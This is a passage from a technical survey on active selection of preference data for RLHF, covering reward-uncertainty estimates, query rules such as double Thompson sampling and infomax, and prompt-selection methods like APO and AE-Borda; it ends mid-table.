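Dropout gets a range of predictions from one network by setting a different random subset of its internal numbers to zero on each run. Mehta and colleagues apply it to a policy trained with DPO, just before the layer that predicts the next word. Each random subset slightly changes the probability of a response and therefore its implicit reward. The version in *RewardUQ* draws 20 subsets and uses the standard deviation of the resulting implicit rewards as the uncertainty.

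This method needs no additional reward models or heads. But the spread depends on the share of numbers the developer chooses to drop, which *RewardUQ* had to tune, trying 1%, 5% and 10%. A wide spread may therefore partly reflect that choice.

### Feature covariance

If the reward is linear in the embedding, there is a formula for the uncertainty and no need for an ensemble. Let $r(x,y) = \theta^\top h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the embedding, and let $d = h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the embeddings of two responses. Under a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the standard deviation of the reward gap is

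$$u = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

The sum runs over the pairs raters have already labeled, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the developer expects, before seeing any labels, that the weights are small. The matrix $H$ shows which directions in the embedding the past comparisons have covered.

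For example, suppose the embedding has two entries, one for length and one for politeness, and raters have labeled 99 pairs that differed by 1 in length and not at all in politeness. With $\lambda = 1$ and every $w_i$ set to 1, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and one that differs by 1 in politeness has an uncertainty of 1.

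Setting the weights to 1 is a common shortcut, which *RewardUQ* also takes, because the true weights change whenever the model does. This shortcut gives a comparison whose outcome is 99% certain as much weight as a close one. It also removes the raters' answers from the formula, so the uncertainty depends only on which pairs the learner has asked about. The learner can therefore update $H$ while it waits for labels and avoid filling a batch with similar pairs.

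### Gradients of the policy

A language model's reward is not linear in any fixed embedding. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, therefore replace the embedding with the gradient of the implicit reward, which lists how much the reward would change if each of the policy's weights changed slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is just the embedding, so this extends the previous formula. The uncertainty of a pair is

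$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2),$$

where $V$ adds up $g_i g_i^\top$ over the pairs selected so far. It is high for a pair that would push the weights in a direction that earlier pairs did not.

A gradient with an entry for every weight would be far too large to store for thousands of candidates. Lin and colleagues first compute it only for a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the model, which is about 1–2% of the model's size. They then use a random projection to compress the result to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products that the formula needs. Keeping fewer numbers gave worse policies, and keeping more did not help. In each round of their experiments, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner chose 50 of the 3,000 pairs. The learner updated $V$ after each choice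 and the policy after each round.

They also scale every gradient to norm 1, because the raw criterion is sensitive to response length. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this bias. Longer texts have smaller gradients according to one passage, which would make the criterion favour short responses, but larger gradients according to another. The scaling improved results on WebGPT, a set of long-form answers, but made little difference on Reddit summaries, whose lengths vary less.

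The theoretical support for this formula is limited. For a sufficiently wide fully connected network, Lin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward gap is at most a constant times the uncertainty, plus a small term. They argue that this bound should also hold for transformers, but acknowledge that one of the two results needed has not been proved. The theorem also assumes unscaled gradients and a training loss with an added penalty, and their experiments used neither.

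The argument for using the policy's own gradients is that different models need different data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference sets. One preference set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. This supports selecting data for a particular model, though it doesn't show that gradients are the best way to do it. The method also needs a forward and backward pass through the model for every candidate, so it suits projects where labels cost much more than compute.

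### Testing joint predictions

To check a model's epistemic uncertainty, we have to test its predictions for several labels at once. A model that gives 50% to both pairs in the opening example may be perfectly accurate on average and still be useless for exploration, because its predictions for individual labels don't distinguish the pairs.

Suppose ten different raters compare the short and the detailed answer. Under a model with a single score, the ten labels are independent coin flips. An ensemble split between 88% and 12% predicts that the labels will lean heavily one way, but not which way. The joint log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole sequence of labels, shows this difference.

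| Ten labels | Single score (50%) | Ensemble (half 88%, half 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for one answer, one for the other | 6.93 | 3.96 |
| Five for each | 6.93 | 11.24 |

The marginal log loss, which scores each label separately using the average prediction, is 0.69 per label in all four cases. The ensemble's joint loss is better if raters do lean one way and worse if they are evenly split, so it can be used to detect unwarranted uncertainty as well as overconfidence.

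Joint predictions matter for exploration because a label's value depends on how it would change predictions for other labels. The prediction for a second label after seeing the first is the joint probability of both divided by the probability of the first. If a model treats all labels as independent, this calculation always returns the original prediction, so no query appears worth asking. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that good performance in a broad class of decision problems, including bandits, requires accurate joint predictions. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark built on simple synthetic problems, found clear differences between methods when it scored ten predictions jointly.

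The labels of two random queries are almost independent, so a joint test of a reward model on them would reveal little. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore used *dyadic sampling*, which picks two queries at random and builds a longer list by drawing repeatedly from those two. After training on 40,000 queries, their single-score model and their ensemble had similar marginal log loss, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss.

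They call this a sanity check, which is about right, because a single-score model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty and almost any reasonable ensemble should beat it. They had also used the joint loss to choose both models' learning rates. The lists mostly repeat the same two queries, so the test shows little about whether a label on one query correctly reduces uncertainty about a related one. A learner relies on that reduction when most prompts come up only once.

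They also followed a single prompt through training. The simulated raters preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points the ensemble's average prediction fell below 50%, but the top of its uncertainty interval (two standard deviations) stayed above 50%, and the ensemble eventually favoured the right response. A learner with a single score ended up favouring the wrong one. This is only one prompt, and the two learners had collected different labels.

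### Where the estimates fail

When the transformer is fixed, the heads can disagree only about differences that its embedding captures. If two responses differ only in that one gives the correct date and the other a wrong one, and their embeddings are almost identical, every head gives them nearly the same score and the estimated uncertainty is close to zero. The feature-covariance formula fails in the same way, because $d$ is then close to zero.

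*RewardUQ* found evidence of this problem. It compared an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout with DPO and the feature-covariance method, training them on three preference datasets and testing them on the RewardBench benchmark. Its ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident errors. No method scored highest in every setting. The two that used fixed embeddings did worse than the other two when they started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models, and much better when they started from models already tuned to predict preferences. The feature-covariance method then had the highest score in most settings. But those tuned models had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so this solution is more useful to developers who can use a model trained on similar preferences than to those whose raters judge something new.

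All four methods were reasonably well calibrated: responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But calibration concerns average predictions, and the study's test of the uncertainty bounds penalises only intervals that are too narrow. *RewardUQ* did not use a joint loss, so it is unclear which of the four methods would guide exploration best.

Training the whole transformer avoids the fixed embedding but again makes it hard to keep the ensemble members different. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned every member from the same language model, giving each a new random final layer and a different random half of the labels. The learner chose 4,096 comparisons of summaries to label, each time taking the most promising of 16 random candidates. None of its selection rules did significantly better than random choice.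 In a separate test with known preference probabilities, the rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its actual error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they started from the same model, and suggest training several separate base models.

The more successful ensemble of Dwaracherla and colleagues also shared one base model, but it had the penalty that kept its heads different from one another. The penalty can't be the only reason it did better, because their learner also had more queries to choose from. It picked from 100 fresh responses to each prompt, while Gleave and Irving's had to use existing pairs.

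Rater disagreement can also be mistaken for a gap in what the reward model has learned. One rule that Gleave and Irving tested picked the comparisons whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. They suggest that it failed because noise varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty, so the rule kept choosing pairs on which people disagree. The simulated raters of Dwaracherla and colleagues were noisy too, and two labels on the same query matched only 62% of the time on average, which is what a 75–25 split would produce. Some reward models predict a variance along with each score, which is easy to confuse with epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* explains that this variance captures noise in the preferences, so a learner that sought out high values of it would collect comparisons on which raters disagree.

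Finally, uncertainty estimates can go out of date as the policy changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of quantiles, then uses held-out examples to set the width of its intervals. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90% coverage, it finds the width each example needs and uses the 901st smallest. This calibration is reliable for new responses that resemble the held-out ones, but alignment training moves the policy toward different responses, for which the intervals may be too narrow.

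Online methods reduce the problem by updating as they go. Asghari and colleagues retrain their differential networks after every 64 labels, and Lin and colleagues recompute the gradients with each new policy. But frequent updates don't guarantee accurate estimates. The main tests don't show whether estimates stay accurate as the policy changes, because *RewardUQ* used fixed datasets and Dwaracherla and colleagues drew all the candidate responses from an unchanged Gemini Nano. A direct test would measure the joint log loss on responses from successive policies, which would require paying for several labels per query.

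## Rules for choosing the two responses

Once the learner can estimate its uncertainty, it needs a rule for choosing a query from the estimates. With all the rules in use, the learner first collects a list of candidate responses to a prompt and scores each one with its reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 100 candidates per prompt, Liu and colleagues used 20, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, but checking all of them takes little compute, because the language model processes each candidate only once and the rest is arithmetic on the scores.

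An invented example shows how the rules differ. A prompt has four candidate responses, and the reward model's heads form two equal-sized groups, which score the candidates as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Group 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

All the heads rank A and B above C and D. Their predictions differ slightly on whether A or B is the best, and strongly on whether C is better than D. The next table gives each group's predicted chance that the response named first wins, and the variance of that chance across the heads.

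| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–D | 88% | 12% | 0.145 |
| A–D | 95% | 62% | 0.027 |
| B–C | 62% | 95% | 0.027 |
| A–B | 62% | 38% | 0.015 |
| A–C | 73% | 92% | 0.009 |
| B–D | 92% | 73% | 0.009 |

### Boltzmann sampling

Boltzmann sampling needs only a point estimate, meaning a single score $r_n$ for each candidate $n$.

1. Give each candidate the weight $e^{r_n/\tau}$.
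2. Draw the first response at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Remove it from the list and draw the second response from the rest in the same way.

$\tau$ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, all the weights are nearly equal and the rule becomes passive sampling. When $\tau$ is near zero, the rule almost always selects the two candidates with the highest scores. In the example, a learner that kept only the average scores would score A and B at 1.75 and C and D at 0. At $\tau = 1$, it would compare A with B about 63% of the time and C with D about 1% of the time.

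This preference for high scores suits a service that wants low cumulative regret. But the rule explores only by chance. If thousands of labels had established that A and B were both worth 1.75, the learner would still compare them 63% of the time, although it had nothing left to learn. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried giving the two responses separate temperatures, which did not help. They also tested many other rules that use a single score and found none better. They take this as a sign that no rule can do much better than Boltzmann sampling without uncertainty estimates. That is plausible, but their evidence covers only the rules they tried.

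### Double Thompson sampling

*Double Thompson sampling* looks for two responses that could each be the best.

1. Draw one head at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
2. Draw a head at random again and take the candidate that this head scores highest.
3. If the two candidates are the same, repeat step 2. After a set number of failed tries, pick the second response at random from the other candidates.

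In the example, a head from group 1 selects A and a head from group 2 selects B, so the query compares A and B. Whichever group is right, the better response is worth 2.0 and the two average 1.75, so the query has a regret of only 0.25. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend this rule for services whose users read both responses.

The name "double Thompson sampling" comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016), which considered a fixed list of $K$ options. As *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) explains, the original algorithm keeps a separate posterior for the winning probability of every pair. It sets aside options unlikely to be the champion, samples a probability for each pair from its posterior, and picks the option that beats the most others in that sample. It then samples again and picks the strongest opponent among the options whose contest with the first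 pick is still uncertain. Its cumulative regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of order $K^2 \log T$. If one option beats all the others, the bound improves to order $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$.

These bounds do not carry over to language models because they depend on counting wins for each pair in a fixed list, and a language model writes a new list for every prompt. The version for language models also draws a whole reward function instead of a probability for each pair. This makes it much simpler, but the original proof no longer applies.

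Liu and colleagues consider double Thompson sampling a poor choice for best-arm identification, because it may keep trying responses whose rewards are confidently estimated to be high and neglect others that might be better. They cite Russo, who was criticizing ordinary Thompson sampling. His objection applies only in part to double Thompson sampling, because step 3 above works like the extra draws in his top-two method.

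A more serious weakness is that the rule does not account for whether a comparison would be informative. Suppose the best answer appears twice among the candidates in different words. Some heads will score one version slightly higher and some the other, so the learner may well use a label to compare the two.

In Melikidze and colleagues' version, the learner draws a score for each candidate separately, from a range that extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the candidate's average score across the heads. With two standard deviations, the range for A in the example is 1.25 to 2.25, and the range for C is −2 to 2. About 7% of such draws put C or D at the top, even though no head ranks either first. Drawing a whole head avoids this because all the scores then come from the same head. However, drawing from ten heads can produce at most ten different winners, and separate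 draws are a crude way to allow for possibilities the ensemble has missed.

### Infomax

*Infomax* ignores whether the responses are good and looks for the comparison the reward model is least sure about.

1. For every pair of candidates, compute each head's probability that the first one wins.
2. Compute the variance of this probability across the heads.
3. Take the pair with the highest variance.

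In the example, infomax chooses C–D, whose variance is more than five times that of any other pair. Both responses are poor, so the query has a regret of 2.0, eight times that of A–B. Infomax is therefore a rule for pure exploration, specifically for learning an accurate reward model.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of this rule that measures uncertainty by the variance of the reward gap instead of the variance of the probability. Suppose half the heads estimate the gap between two responses as 6 and the other half as 10. The variance of the gap is 4, the same as for C–D. But every head gives the better response at least a 99.7% chance of winning, so we would learn almost nothing from the label. The variance of the probability is close to zero for this pair, which makes it the safer measure.

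### What a label on C and D is worth

Dwaracherla and colleagues note that infomax may use labels to refine the scores of responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor. The example seems to be such a case, since no head ranks C or D first. Even so, a label on C and D may give the learner information about which of the four responses is best, depending on how the heads' two disagreements are related.

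With only two groups of heads, the heads that score C above D are the same ones that score A above B. If the rater picks C, Bayes' rule raises the weight on group 1 from 50% to 88%, and A becomes the clear favourite although the rater never saw it. Asking about C and D is a better way to decide between A and B than asking about A and B directly. The groups' estimates of the gap between C and D differ by 4, while their estimates of the gap between A and B differ by only 1, so the rater's answer on C and D shows more reliably which group is right.

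Such a link needs a reason. For example, A and C might both be brief while B and D are detailed, so both comparisons test the same taste. If the comparisons concern unrelated qualities, we should expect heads with every combination of rankings. Suppose the heads fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of a ranking of A and B with a ranking of C and D. A label on C and D then leaves the chance that A is the best at exactly 50%. The table shows how often the learner would correctly identify the better of A and B after one label.

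| Query | Two groups (linked) | Four groups (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| C–D | 88% | 50% |
| A–D | 67% | 53% |
| A–B | 62% | 62% |

So the usual objection to infomax is correct when the disagreements are unrelated. Double Thompson sampling is more dependable for this prompt because a label on A and B is equally useful in both cases.

But a label is usually most useful for what we can learn from it about other prompts. If C is brief and D is detailed, the label is evidence about how much raters value brevity. We can use that evidence to choose between the best candidates for another prompt, even if A and B are equally long. In the tests of Melikidze and colleagues, reward models trained on infomax's pairs scored higher on a general benchmark than those trained on pairs from double Thompson sampling. This argument fails when the disagreement concerns a quality that only bad responses have.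 For example, learning which of two kinds of gibberish raters dislike more rarely helps to choose between good answers.

The learner can also restrict infomax to responses that matter for the current prompt. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proposes Maximum-Informative-Pair, which keeps only the candidates that could beat each of the others on an optimistic estimate, then selects the most uncertain pair among them. In the example, C and D drop out because every head ranks them below both A and B, so the learner asks about A and B. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) notes that this restriction directs exploration to the differences that matter for distinguishing the best arms.

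Melikidze and colleagues credit infomax to Saha, who proposed Maximum-Informative-Pair, and mention guarantees for identifying the best response. But their own rule drops the restriction on which pairs can be chosen and selects the pair with the widest interval among all pairs, so the guarantees may not hold for it.

### The mixed rule

Liu and colleagues recommend a different rule for developers who pay annotators. It chooses the first response as double Thompson sampling does and the second much as infomax does.

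1. Draw one head at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
2. For every other candidate, compute each head's probability that the response from step 1 beats it.
3. Take the candidate for which this probability has the highest variance across the heads.

If the learner draws a head from group 1, it picks A. The variances of A against B, C and D are 0.015, 0.009 and 0.027, so it pairs A with D, where the variance is largest. If it draws a head from group 2, it picks B and pairs it with C. The average regret of these queries is about 1.1, compared with 0.25 for double Thompson sampling and 2.0 for infomax.

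Every query now includes a response that could be the best, so the learner can't use a label on two responses that every head scores low. The rule also avoids near-duplicates, for which the variance is close to zero. However, the partner need not have any chance of being the best. When the disagreements are unrelated, a label on A and D raises the chance of naming the better of A and B only from 50% to 53%. The label mostly improves the estimate of how far D falls short of A. Like infomax, the mixed rule depends partly on the label being useful for other prompts.

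The idea comes from *preferential Bayesian optimization*, a search for the best setting of a design by comparing settings two at a time. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), the learner draws a plausible model, picks the setting that does best in it, and then picks the opponent with the greatest variance against that setting. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compared nine rules on benchmark problems, with 80 comparisons in each run. The 2017 rule came fourth, a related rule called Maximally Uncertain Challenge tied for first, and random choice came last. One popular rule did only slightly better than random, probably because it often compared a setting with itself. The rules for language models prevent this by requiring two different responses. The rankings may not hold for text, where the learner can compare only responses that a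 model has written.

The first response may also not need to be drawn at random, since the top-two methods of Jourdan and colleagues work without a random leader. Their proof does not cover comparisons, but given their result, a version of the mixed rule that always picks the response with the highest average score first seems worth testing.

### Why near-ties are poor training data

Infomax and the mixed rule choose pairs by how informative their labels would be for training the reward model. If the developer trains the policy with DPO, each labelled pair also changes the policy directly, and a pair can be useful for training the reward model but not the policy, or the reverse.

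Let $p$ be the chance that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $\Delta$ be the current difference between their implicit rewards. Averaged over the rater's possible answers, a training step on the DPO loss moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is 0 and $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5. If the better response wins 62% of the time, the factor $p - \sigma(\Delta)$ is about 0.12. If it wins 95% of the time, the factor is 0.45, so the average push toward the better response is almost four times as strong. Each label on the closer pair still changes the policy, but raters disagree so often that their labels mostly cancel out. If the two responses are also worded alike, the bracket is small too, because a weight change that makes one more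 likely does the same for the other.

This is a drawback of double Thompson sampling, which tends to pair two good responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker gradients slow the policy's learning, in addition to any loss of information. Melikidze and colleagues examined datasets produced by double Thompson sampling and found that it did identify high-quality responses, but the gaps between the paired responses were too small for effective training.

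The formula is specific to DPO. With reinforcement learning, the labelled pairs affect the policy only through the reward model. A selection rule that works well with a separate reward model may therefore do badly when DPO trains the policy directly on the same pairs.

### Rules that look for a large gap

Melikidze and colleagues build on the *Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. It holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. Geng and colleagues applied it without raters. They always paired a response from a small Qwen 3 model (0.6 billion parameters) with one from a large Qwen 3 model (32 billion) and treated the large model's response as the winner. Melikidze and colleagues wanted to find large gaps among responses from many models and have a judge label the pairs. They proposed two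 rules, which both use the lower and upper bounds of each candidate's range of plausible scores.

*Double reverse Thompson sampling* pairs a response that may be the best with one that may be the worst.

1. Draw a score for each candidate at random from between its bounds, and take the candidate with the highest score.
2. Draw new scores in the same way, and take the candidate with the lowest score.
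3. If the two candidates are the same, repeat step 2. After a set number of failed tries, pick the second response at random from the other candidates.

*DeltaUCB* involves no random draws.

1. For every ordered pair, subtract the lower bound of the second candidate from the upper bound of the first, and apply the sigmoid. The result is the highest plausible chance that the first one wins.
2. Take the pair for which this chance is highest.

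In the example, bounds of one standard deviation run from 1.5 to 2.0 for A and B, and from −1 to 1 for C and D. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB gives each of these four pairs the same optimistic winning chance, 95%. Across the heads, however, A–D has three times the variance of A–C. Separate bounds for each response lose this difference because they don't record which scores came from the same head.

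Both rules are a form of pure exploration because they serve the final policy, but they don't select the most uncertain comparisons. On average the heads already give A a 79% chance of beating D and an 83% chance of beating C, so the answer is predictable. The query is meant to provide a clear training example. The rules still explore to some extent, because an uncertain response has a wide range and can therefore look like the best or the worst. Their cumulative regret is high by design, since nearly every query includes a response that seems poor. This makes them unsuitable for live users, and annotators will have to read a lot of bad text.

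MaxMinLCB (Pásztor et al., 2024) uses the same bounds in the opposite way. The learner assumes the worst plausible scores and picks as its first response the one with the best chance against its strongest rival. The second response is the rival that could most plausibly beat the first. In the example these are A and B, so MaxMinLCB resembles double Thompson sampling but is less random, and it also tends to produce near-ties.

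The choices in the example are as follows.

| Rule | Pair | Average regret of the query | What the rule seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann sampling ($\tau = 1$) | A–B, 63% of the time | 0.58 | High scores |
| Double Thompson sampling | A–B | 0.25 | Two possible best responses |
| Infomax | C–D | 2.00 | The most uncertain comparison |
| Mixed rule | A–D or B–C | 1.13 | An uncertain opponent for a possible best response |
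| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A or B with C or D | 1.13 | A probable gap in quality |
| DeltaUCB | A or B with C or D | 1.13 | The largest plausible gap in quality |

### Where the candidates come from

A rule can only select from the candidates it has. In principle, step 1 of double Thompson sampling selects the response with the highest score among all possible texts. Liu and colleagues note that nobody can search that many texts, so they sample candidates from the policy and take the highest-scoring one. If the policy would write an excellent response once in 1,000 attempts, a list of 20 candidates includes it 2% of the time and a list of 100 about 10% of the time. When the list leaves it out, the learner cannot ask about it, however uncertain the reward model may be.

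Dwaracherla and colleagues did not train a new policy either. They drew their candidates from an unchanged Gemini Nano, and their final system generates 100 responses with the same model and returns the one with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-N sampling*. The learner therefore only has to identify the best of 100 ordinary responses. This makes selection rules simple to compare, but a better reward model can never lead to responses that Gemini Nano would not have written.

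Liu and colleagues instead sample from the latest policy, so the candidates improve during training. But labels from raters train the policy toward what raters prefer overall, and it may stop writing the unusual responses that only one or two heads score highly, which Thompson sampling needs. To counter this, Liu and colleagues also train the policy on labels from randomly drawn heads, which make up about 30% of its training data after the first 1,000 samples. These labels require no queries to raters, and the learner keeps them out of the reward model's training data so that the reward model does not learn from its own predictions.

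Melikidze and colleagues got varied candidate responses by using 30 open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, each model received a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. The resulting list nearly always contains both very good and very bad responses, which the large-gap rules depend on. Twenty samples from a single well-trained policy would differ much less, so the same rules would have only small gaps to choose from.

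Using a pool of models also has drawbacks. The method needs fewer labels but more computation, because the developer has to generate 30 responses for every prompt and then uses only two. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that future versions should choose which models to use before generating any responses. Many of the responses will also be ones that the policy in training would rarely generate, so the labels may do little to correct its own mistakes.

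### Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning

The rules so far compare single responses, but a user may judge a chatbot only after several exchanges. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons between whole *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions. A rater says which of two trajectories is better overall, but not which step made the difference. The learner doesn't know the reward or how its actions affect what happens next, such as how a user will reply.

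Their algorithm, *Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning* (PSPL), is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling. The learner first uses a set of existing comparisons to form a posterior over both unknowns. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw two plausible models of the world, each consisting of a reward function and a set of probabilities for what follows each action.
2. Compute the best policy for each model.
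3. Run each policy once to produce two trajectories.
4. Ask the rater which trajectory is better, and update the posterior.

After the last comparison, the learner returns the best policy for the most probable model.

PSPL's steps are very close to those of an earlier algorithm in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which also draws two policies from the posterior and compares their trajectories. PSPL differs mainly in how it uses the existing comparisons and in aiming for low simple regret. It also doesn't require the two policies to differ, which is the requirement that gives top-two sampling its advantage. As the posterior narrows, both draws will tend to produce the same policy. The trajectories can still differ by chance and teach the learner something about the reward, but the learner is no longer testing a leader against a challenger.

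PSPL also models the rater's quality with two numbers. One measures how consistently the rater follows their own judgement, with zero meaning they choose at random, and the other measures how close that judgement is to the true reward. A learner that has these numbers can give more weight to comparisons from a competent rater.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on the simple regret, which they describe as the first Bayesian guarantee of this kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. With $S$ possible situations, $A$ possible actions, $H$ steps in each trajectory and $K$ new comparisons, and with the set of existing comparisons held fixed, the simple regret is with high probability at most of order

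$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. For a tiny problem with 10 situations, 4 actions and 5 steps, $S^2AH^3$ is 50,000, and the expression falls to 0.5 only after 200,000 comparisons, when the largest possible regret is 5. An upper bound like this can be far too pessimistic, so it doesn't mean that PSPL would really need so many.

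The full bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the number of existing comparisons grows. This factor deserves some caution because Agnihotri and colleagues say that existing comparisons help less if they cover few of the relevant situations, yet the factor in their theorem depends only on the number of comparisons, the rater's competence and a few constants.

For language models, the dependence on $S$ makes the guarantee uninformative. If a situation is the text so far, even 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{94}$ situations. The exact posterior is also impractical to compute for large problems, so Agnihotri and colleagues devised an approximation. The learner fits the model twice and treats the two fitted models as draws from the posterior. For each fit, it leaves out a random quarter or so of the new comparisons and about 40% of the existing ones,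 and adds random noise to its prior assumptions. They tested the approximation on two standard control problems and on image generation, where a trajectory is the series of steps that turns random noise into a picture. It did better than the 2019 algorithm, but they did not test it on a language model.

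## Choosing prompts and deciding when to ask

The selection rules so far choose two responses to a given prompt. When a developer has more prompts than labels, the choice of prompt matters too, because a label on a prompt that the model already handles well changes little. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. A model asked whether it is an AI assistant says yes in slightly different words each time, so it hardly matters which response the rater prefers. But the same model may either refuse or comply when asked how to hack a computer, and the label shows which the rater prefers.

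Suppose the policy already responds well to 90% of a developer's prompts. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will then include about 900 of these. Labelling them still has some value, because the reward model generalises from those labels to other prompts, but the learner could probably learn more from labels on the prompts the policy doesn't handle well.

### What a random sample can miss

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, say that choosing prompts uniformly at random leaves the policy with a constant shortfall. Their theorem shows only that random choice very probably fails in at least one alignment problem with far fewer labels than prompts.

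The problem has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. For every prompt except one, the features of the better response minus those of the worse one are $(1, 0)$. For the odd prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A small random sample will probably leave out the odd prompt. If it does, and the better response wins every sampled comparison, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the worse response to the odd prompt higher, so the policy loses $\alpha/2$ in reward on that prompt.

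Das and colleagues make this outcome likely by setting $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, so that raters pick the better response with probability $1 - 1/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, choosing prompts at random then fails at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the odd prompt is about 9.2. A learner that looked for unfamiliar pairs would select the odd prompt by its second query.

The loss is large only if we judge the policy by its worst prompt, as Das and colleagues do. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about rare prompts where mistakes are serious, such as questions about the dose of a medicine, but it doesn't show that choosing prompts at random wastes many labels on an ordinary dataset.

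### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues' remedy, *Active Preference Optimization* (APO), uses the covariance-based uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is now the difference between the embeddings of two responses.

1. For every prompt, find the pair of responses with the highest uncertainty.
2. Ask about the prompt whose most uncertain pair has the highest uncertainty of all.
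3. Add the label and refit the reward model.

At the end, the learner averages the weights from all the rounds and returns the policy that picks the response with the highest score. If the reward is linear in $d$ known features, then with high probability the shortfall on the worst prompt after $T$ labels is at most of order

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. The constant $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all plausible reward gaps. It is 4 if every gap is close to zero and about 150 if gaps can reach 5. Large gaps make learning harder because comparisons with a nearly certain outcome carry little information.

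The absolute size of this bound is of little use for planning a budget. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives an embedding dimension of 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At that dimension, even with $\kappa = 4$, the expression falls to 1 only after about 67 million labels. The bound also doesn't show that APO beats random choice on typical data, because the error of ordinary logistic regression also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ if random prompts cover every direction of the embedding reasonably often.

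The version of APO in the experiments selects from existing pairs, so choosing a prompt also fixes the responses. In one test, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of the rater. APO chose from 5,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on the 5% it selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In another test, Gemma-2B learned from 2,000 labels on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. In both tests, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs about 60% of the time, and in the first it did so with a quarter of the labels.

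Both set-ups favour active selection. The sentiment classifier gives labels without noise, so the learner never wastes a label on a pair that raters disagree about. For the dialogues, Das and colleagues built a training pool in which 56% of the pairs were close in reward, compared with about 43% in the data they drew from. They chose this mix to show the importance of careful selection, and they acknowledge that it is likely to hurt random sampling. Both tests compared active selection only with random choice.

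### AE-Borda

APO asks about whatever it is most unsure of, even if the answer could not change which response the policy gives. *AE-Borda*, the method of Mehta and colleagues, looks for prompts on which the policy itself might be wrong. It scores each response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from all possible responses, which is called the *Borda score*:

$$f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

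The response with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score. If the learner draws the opponent at random, each label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of one response's score. This turns the dueling bandit into an ordinary bandit, where the learner can compute upper and lower bounds on each response's score. An invented example with two prompts shows how the method uses these bounds.

| Prompt | Response | Lower bound | Upper bound |
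|---|---|---|---|
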